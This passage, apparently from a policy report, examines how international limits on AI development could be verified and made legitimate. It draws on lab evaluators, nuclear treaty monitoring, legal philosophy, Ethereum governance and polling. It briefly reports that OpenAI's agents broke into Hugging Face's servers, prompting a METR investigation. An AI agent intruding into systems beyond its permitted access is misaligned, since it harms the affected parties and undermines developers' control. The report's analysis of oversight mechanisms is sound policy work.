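Britain's proposal is much less specific. The Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027, has four guardrails, including that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), doesn't say who would choose the experts, what they could see or what would happen if a company refused them access. It asks companies to be transparent and offers them evaluations by Britain's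 AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The checks would also depend on expert judgment, because they concern how developers manage risk rather than how much computing they use, which a device can count. So far the Compact commits its supporters to the principle of outside checks without giving any party a way to carry them out.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

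Some dangers don't show up in a chip register or a count of operations, such as a model behaving badly in internal tests or a manager overruling a warning. Amodei therefore wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, meaning they could see much of what the staff see. Anthropic has already accepted such evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

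An evaluator who works in the company's offices learns far more than a visitor, but depends on the company in ways that a network tap doesn't. The company issues the evaluator's pass, decides which meetings count as relevant and employs everyone the evaluator talks to. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how much it can matter that the company employs these people.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who published a letter to the company's leadership on 8 October. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR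 was his job and that the company gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI denies this. It says a "thorough investigation" found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It has not said publicly what information was involved or who received it.

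Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. A company has to be able to punish people who leak its secrets, but if it alone decides which conversations with its evaluator are leaks, it controls what the evaluator learns.

The three researchers fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. If they are right, violations could become much less likely to be reported. Suppose 20 employees know about a violation and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%. Informants are among the few checks that are ready today, so an agreement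 signed soon would depend heavily on them.

A contract or a law could settle the boundary in advance by treating anything an employee tells an accredited evaluator as authorised and making the evaluator responsible for keeping it confidential. The company could still act against an employee who gave the same material to a journalist or a competitor. Evaluators would also be more independent if somebody other than the company paid them and only a regulator could end their access. Companies would object that evaluators can leak too, and that some go on to work for competitors. Those risks are real, but METR's value to OpenAI as a witness also depends on OpenAI being unable to silence it.

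### Inspectors who spied and stations that anyone can hear

The most damaging precedent for international inspection comes from Iraq. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. UNSCOM destroyed a great deal, despite years of Iraqi concealment. But it relied heavily on staff and equipment lent by governments, and Iraq repeatedly accused it of working for American intelligence.

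The accusation turned out to be partly true. UNSCOM had begun intercepting Iraqi communications to find out where officials were hiding weapons. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this operation to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's government for its own purposes. The inspectors had left the month before, just ahead of American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. The UN replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to the inspectors. No weapons inspectors from either body worked in Iraq for almost four years.

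Iraq had reasons to obstruct UNSCOM besides the spying, but the spying gave it a respectable excuse. Information about where a government hides its weapons can also reveal where its leaders sleep. AI inspections have the same problem, because the training code that proves compliance is also what a competitor would most like to read. Staffing rules like Blix's can help, but a device that sends out only hashes helps more, because an inspector with divided loyalties has less to pass on.

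The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, avoids much of the need to trust an inspector. It is designed to have 321 stations around the world, which record vibrations in the ground and oceans, very low sounds in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. A centre in Vienna gives every member state both the raw data and its own analysis. The centre doesn't accuse countries of testing, and each government can have its own scientists study the data and reach its own conclusion. In 2006, more than 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton.

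The network that monitors the nuclear test ban treaty has two advantages over any system for monitoring AI. Distant stations can detect an underground explosion, whereas a training run can leave few signs outside the building. Seismic recordings also reveal no trade secrets, while records of a training run might. The treaty is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The network has worked for decades anyway, but until the treaty takes effect, members cannot demand an on-site inspection when the recordings look suspicious.

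Sharing the data with everyone has helped even when a host stopped cooperating. In August 2019, within days of a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia said that transmission was voluntary, but it couldn't hide the gap because every member was expecting the readings.

If the taps at data centres sent each hash to all the parties to an agreement, and not only to an American or Chinese auditor, a small country would learn almost nothing about the models inside. But it could keep its own copy of the hashes, confirm during an audit that nobody had replaced the record, and notice when a data centre stopped sending them.

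## Whether neutrality makes a rule legitimate

When sociologists call a rule legitimate, they usually mean that the people who live under it accept it. Philosophers usually mean that those people ought to obey it, even when they would rather not. A rule can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, although no slave had a duty to obey the laws that upheld it, and a fair and necessary tax can still start a revolt. A limit on AI development needs acceptance to work, because the companies and governments it restricts can resist it. It must also be a rule they ought to obey if its supporters want to say that resisting it is wrong.

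### Why people accept a rule

In his March 2021 essay "The Most Important Scarce Resource Is Legitimacy", Buterin defines legitimacy as "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", in which people play their part in an outcome because they expect everyone else to do the same. Drivers keep to one side of the road for this reason, whichever side it is. The definition resembles the common-knowledge condition in his 2020 essay, except that the shared belief need not be about fairness.

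Vitalik Buterin lists six sources of legitimacy: brute force, continuity with the past, fairness, an accepted process, good performance and participation in the decision. He treats credible neutrality as one kind of fairness among others. He also says that people may treat something as legitimate even if an observer finds it horrible, though it is more likely to lose its legitimacy if enough people come to find it horrible too.

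A limit on AI would be short of several of the other sources of legitimacy. A new rule has no continuity. A legislature can supply an accepted process within a country, but there is no world legislature, and most countries would probably take little part in negotiating an international limit. Performance would also be hard to demonstrate, because when a limit prevents a catastrophe, people see only its drawbacks, and critics can always say the danger was imaginary.

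Acceptance and neutrality can conflict, as one of Buterin's own examples suggests. In early 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind the blockchain Steem, which owned about 20% of the chain's coins. Users believed the company had agreed never to vote with those coins. Sun won control of the chain anyway, with help from coins that exchanges were storing for customers. The users then copied the ledger to a new chain, Hive, but left out the coins used in the takeover, including Sun's. This was not neutral, because it singled out their opponents, yet Buterin presents Hive's success as an example of legitimacy.

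He also says that legitimacy matters only in coordination games, where people gain by doing what others do. AI limits may not meet this condition. Suppose a company earns 3 if it and its rival both keep to a limit. If cheating alone would earn it 2, it will comply once it expects the rival to comply. If cheating alone would earn it 4, expecting the rival to comply makes cheating more tempting, because the company would gain 1. With a 50% chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed 2 to remove that gain. A company that fears a catastrophe may think cheating would earn it 2 while a sceptical competitor thinks it would earn 4, and only the competitor would need the threat of a fine to comply.

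### Older tests of a good rule

Legal philosophers were making lists like Buterin's before blockchains existed. The American Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways, each of which corresponds to a requirement for law. Fuller thought that a system that completely failed any one of these requirements would not be law. The names used below for the eight requirements come from a list by the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, and the comparison with the four rules is this report's own.

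| Fuller's requirement | What it means | Nearest of the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Officials make rules, not orders to individuals | Name no people or outcomes |
| Publicity | People can find out what the rules are | Be open |
| Congruence | Officials act as the rules say | Be publicly verifiable |
| Intelligibility | People can understand the rules | Be simple |
| Stability | The rules don't change too often | Change seldom |
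| Prospectivity | The rules cover future conduct, not past conduct | None |
| Consistency | Obeying one rule doesn't mean breaking another | None |
| Practicability | People are able to comply | None |

All three requirements without a counterpart matter for AI. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was not practicable because Anthropic had no reliable way to apply it only to foreign users. A lower threshold that also covered existing models would not be prospective, and a developer that had already published a model's weights couldn't comply. A developer could face inconsistent duties if one law required it to publish an incident report and another required it to keep the details secret.

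The lists also differ in purpose. Fuller wanted people to be able to plan their lives around the law, while Buterin wants to stop a rule's author from favoring friends. This affects how simple a rule should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) recounts Montesquieu's view that despots tend to have very simple laws and apply them without hearing objections, whereas complicated procedures protect people from power. An AI limit could follow both Buterin and Montesquieu if it had one simple number and a fairly elaborate right of appeal.

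The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Road to Serfdom*, wanted "rules fixed and announced beforehand" to bind every government action. He thought general rules should work without officials having to predict their effects on particular people. Writing towards the end of the Second World War, he didn't want governments to carry wartime planning into peacetime. The soft pause would put the world into what Buterin calls "wartime mode", which is the kind of exception Hayek wanted to confine. Critics of Hayek's strictness include some scholars of administrative law who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, consider it "absurd" to treat all official discretion as arbitrary.

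Buchanan and Congleton (1998), in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest*, extend Hayek's principle from law to politics. Their main argument is about efficiency, as an invented example shows. Suppose three companies vote on a rule under which two of them would gain 40 each and the third would lose 100. The two would pass it, although the three together would lose 20. If they had to share gains and losses equally, each would lose about 7 and all three would vote no. Buchanan also objects to governments that use their own supposed wisdom to sort citizens into the deserving and undeserving, much as Buterin objects to the idea that the most careful laboratory should lead.

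The principle requires only that whatever a government does applies to everyone, so it doesn't settle how strict the government should be. A ban on all AI research would pass if it applied to everyone, and so would having no limits.

### Equal rules for unequal parties

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, thought the rule of law was a real but limited virtue. He compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better at cutting whatever its owner wants to cut. Raz says that an undemocratic system with racial segregation and religious persecution might in principle follow the rule of law better than enlightened Western democracies do. McIlwaine quotes this passage in order to criticise it in *Denying Human Rights, Upholding the Rule of Law*.

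Credible neutrality would rule out some of what Raz describes, such as segregation laws, which openly discriminate. But it wouldn't rule out his example of extensive poverty, which can persist under property laws that single nobody out. Neutrality also concerns the parties a rule might favour, but a rule can harm other people too. A limit on AI development could treat every developer identically and still expose billions of people to a risk they never agreed to bear.

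Raz's own theory of authority gives neutrality little weight. Roughly, he thought that a person should obey an authority if doing so helps them act on the good reasons they already have. By that standard, a company with good reason to avoid a catastrophe should follow a limit that makes one less likely, even if the limit costs it more than its rivals. On this view, the fifth question in the test for AI limits, whether the limit reduces the danger, matters more than the other four.

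Another objection is that equal rules can burden people very unequally when their circumstances differ. Anatole France joked that the law, in its majestic equality, forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Hayek accepted that general rules produce economic inequality, but he thought it important that this inequality "is not designed to affect particular people in a particular way" (quoted in *Socialism and Rule of Law*, 2009). He also argued that a government can give different people the same result only by treating them differently. *Toward a Critique of Normative Justice* concludes instead that formal equality isn't enough and that the rule of law, as Raz describes it, entrenches a class bias in the American constitution.

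Hayek's defence is weaker for AI because the people who set a limit can usually foresee whom it will hurt, as the choice between a common cap and a proportional cut showed. They also have to decide whether to treat countries or people equally. If every country could run the same amount of AI computing, Iceland would have over 3,000 times as much per person as India. If every person had an equal share, Iceland would be unable to train a large model, while India might train several. Both rules are simple and general, so neutrality gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

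### Breath tests in Queensland and Scotland

Much research suggests that people accept an authority more readily when they think it has treated them fairly, even if they dislike its decision. Psychologists call this kind of fairness procedural justice. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that find a correlation between perceived fairness and acceptance, but researchers have also run experiments with traffic police.

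*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment at 60 roadblocks in Queensland, Australia. At half of them, chosen at random, officers carried out the usual breath test, which took less than 20 seconds. At the other half, officers followed a longer script in which they told drivers that the stop was random, explained why they worried about drink-driving, asked for the driver's views on policing, and ended by thanking the driver. Officers gave out 21,000 questionnaires, and drivers returned 2,762, or 13.2%, according to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*.

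The script seemed to have a small effect. Satisfaction with the police rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and drivers' reports of their own compliance rose by 0.07. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random driver who heard the script would be more satisfied than a random driver who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the script had no effect. CrimeSolutions also reports that 17.4% of the drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5% of the others. The question didn't distinguish between better and worse opinions, so some of these drivers may have come to think worse of the police.

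MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to reproduce the result in Scotland over Christmas 2013. They sorted all 20 of the country's road policing units into matched pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to use the new approach. Scottish officers disliked the idea of a script, so they worked from a list of key messages and gave each driver a leaflet. Drivers returned 816 of the 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%).

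Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the ordinary units but not in the units with the new treatment. The treatment therefore seemed to make both worse, but only at the 10% significance level. It had no significant effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy. MacQueen and Bradford can't say why. Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to build rapport, and at least 80% of drivers were positive on every measure, so there was little to improve. The extra messages may also have lengthened the stops or made the officers sound scripted. In *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, a presentation about the study, MacQueen and Bradford add that such a treatment is hard to separate from the organisation that delivers it.

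A wider review, *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, found that efforts to make policing seem more legitimate had positive average effects on every outcome. The effect on legitimacy, the most relevant outcome here, was the only one that was not statistically significant.

These trials are weak evidence about AI limits. The researchers varied how officers behaved, but drivers in both groups faced the same law, so the trials did not test the effect of making a rule neutral. In Queensland, telling drivers that the stop was random drew attention to a neutral procedure the police already used. Most drivers lost about a minute, whereas an AI company could lose billions of dollars and would judge a limit with the help of lawyers and economists. MacQueen and Bradford also explain that the theory predicts the largest effects when people identify with the group that an authority represents.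 An engineer in Shanghai is unlikely to feel that way about an American inspector.

The Scottish result suggests that if engineers at a data centre already consider the inspectors fair, a longer speech about fairness may only annoy them.

### When Ethereum broke its own rules

In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance, so an investor could request the same money again before the first withdrawal had finished. That June, an attacker did this repeatedly and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The program had run exactly as written, so some people argued that the attacker had broken no rule.

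A built-in delay stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote an update that moved the money to a new program, from which the investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Most users adopted the update on 20 July. A minority kept the original ledger running, and it became Ethereum Classic.

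The reversal broke the rule against writing particular people or outcomes into a mechanism, because it changed one result after the event to benefit identifiable investors. Several prominent developers, including Buterin, had also served as curators of The DAO, so they had some stake in its reputation. There was still a respectable case for the change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ancient writers on law accepted that general rules handle some cases badly and that judges should occasionally depart from them. Ethereum also kept most of its users after breaking the rule. Buterin pointed out in 2021 that Ethereum could raise enormous resources while the "technologically near-identical" Ethereum Classic couldn't, and he attributed the difference to legitimacy.

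In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many digital wallets depended on, which froze about 514,000 ether, worth some $150 million. The owners asked for a rescue like the one The DAO's investors had received. In another informal vote the following April, holders of about 55% of the participating ether opposed it, and the money stayed frozen. The two cases differed in some ways, but an owner of a frozen wallet could fairly ask why The DAO's investors had deserved better. A government that exempted one sympathetic company from an AI limit would face the same question from every company that applied afterwards.

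Ethereum later had the opposite problem, when many of its operators stopped being neutral even though its rules still were. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. Ethereum's code still treated Tornado Cash transactions like any others. But most of the validators, who add blocks to the chain, got their blocks through a few intermediaries called relays, and some relays left out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. At their peak in November 2022, those relays supplied about 79% of blocks, according to the tracking site MEV Watch.

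Tornado Cash users could still get their transactions through, because blocks from other sources could include them. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so with 79% of blocks closed to them, these users would have waited about 57 seconds on average instead of 12. The share of closed blocks fell to roughly a third by mid-2023 as validators switched to relays that didn't filter, although some large block-building companies later began to filter. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by imposing sanctions on the service's unchangeable code, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

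A soft pause would be more fragile in this respect, because a single signer could stop the world's data centres by giving in to its government, whereas Tornado Cash stayed usable with only one willing validator in five. The Ethereum Foundation has since made resistance to censorship one of its core principles, and says that "no social layer should override protocol guarantees lightly". The word "lightly" leaves room for another rescue like that of The DAO, and somebody would have to judge when the cause was serious enough.

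### An unequal treaty that nearly everyone joined

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has won wide acceptance with very little neutrality. It came into force in 1970 and lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to its other members. It defines a nuclear-weapon state, without naming any, as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That cutoff included China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, and the negotiators knew which countries it would favour. Even so, about 190 countries have joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never have, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

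Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb agreed not to acquire it and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange it. The five nuclear powers also undertook to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Probably more important, each country gained some assurance that its neighbours weren't building bombs. Many also joined because a superpower protected or pressured them.

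India resented the arrangement most openly, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian diplomat, called it "nuclear apartheid". Many members are unhappy too, because the disarmament clause sets no amounts or dates. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, but all five powers still have some. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Yet members agreed in 1995 to extend the older treaty indefinitely, and only North Korea has tried to leave.

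The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme deserve some of the credit. Still, the treaty shows that countries will accept an openly unequal rule if it makes them safer and gives them something in return. In Buterin's terms, performance, continuity and some force made up for the lack of fairness.

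An AI limit that preserved an American or Chinese lead would need a similar bargain. Suppose joining would cost a smaller country 3 units of income, and the limit would give it protection worth 5 units if it joined and 4.8 if it stayed out. Joining would add only 0.2 units of protection, so members would have to offer the country other benefits worth at least 2.8 units and withhold them from countries that stayed out. These benefits could include cheap access to the best permitted models, a guaranteed share of computing power, or seats on the body that runs the tests. Setting precise amounts and dates would help members avoid the complaints about disarmament.

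Giving up advanced AI may be a greater sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons was. A country can grow rich without a bomb, but growing rich without advanced AI may be much harder, so its resentment could increase every year. Sharing a technology can also spread its dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Giving countries access to models on a provider's servers would be safer than giving them the weights, because the provider could cut off anyone who misused the models. But after the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, other governments have good reason to doubt that such access would last.

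### Public support for slowing AI

Many Americans want AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI is developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

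These answers give a government some reason to act, but they don't show support for any particular rule. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a threshold, a licensing agency, a total ban or just better schools. If the 64% split evenly between a threshold, licences and a soft pause, and each group rejected the other two proposals, about 21% of adults would support each proposal. The question about speed also left out possible drawbacks of a limit, such as more expensive services or a Chinese lead, and whether it should treat every company alike.

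American opinion is also a poor guide to how people elsewhere would see a worldwide limit. Ipsos found in a 2026 survey of 32 countries that people in Europe and North America were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Even if a limit's text treated all countries alike, people in Ohio might see it as overdue caution while people in Jakarta saw it as a rich country stopping others from catching up.
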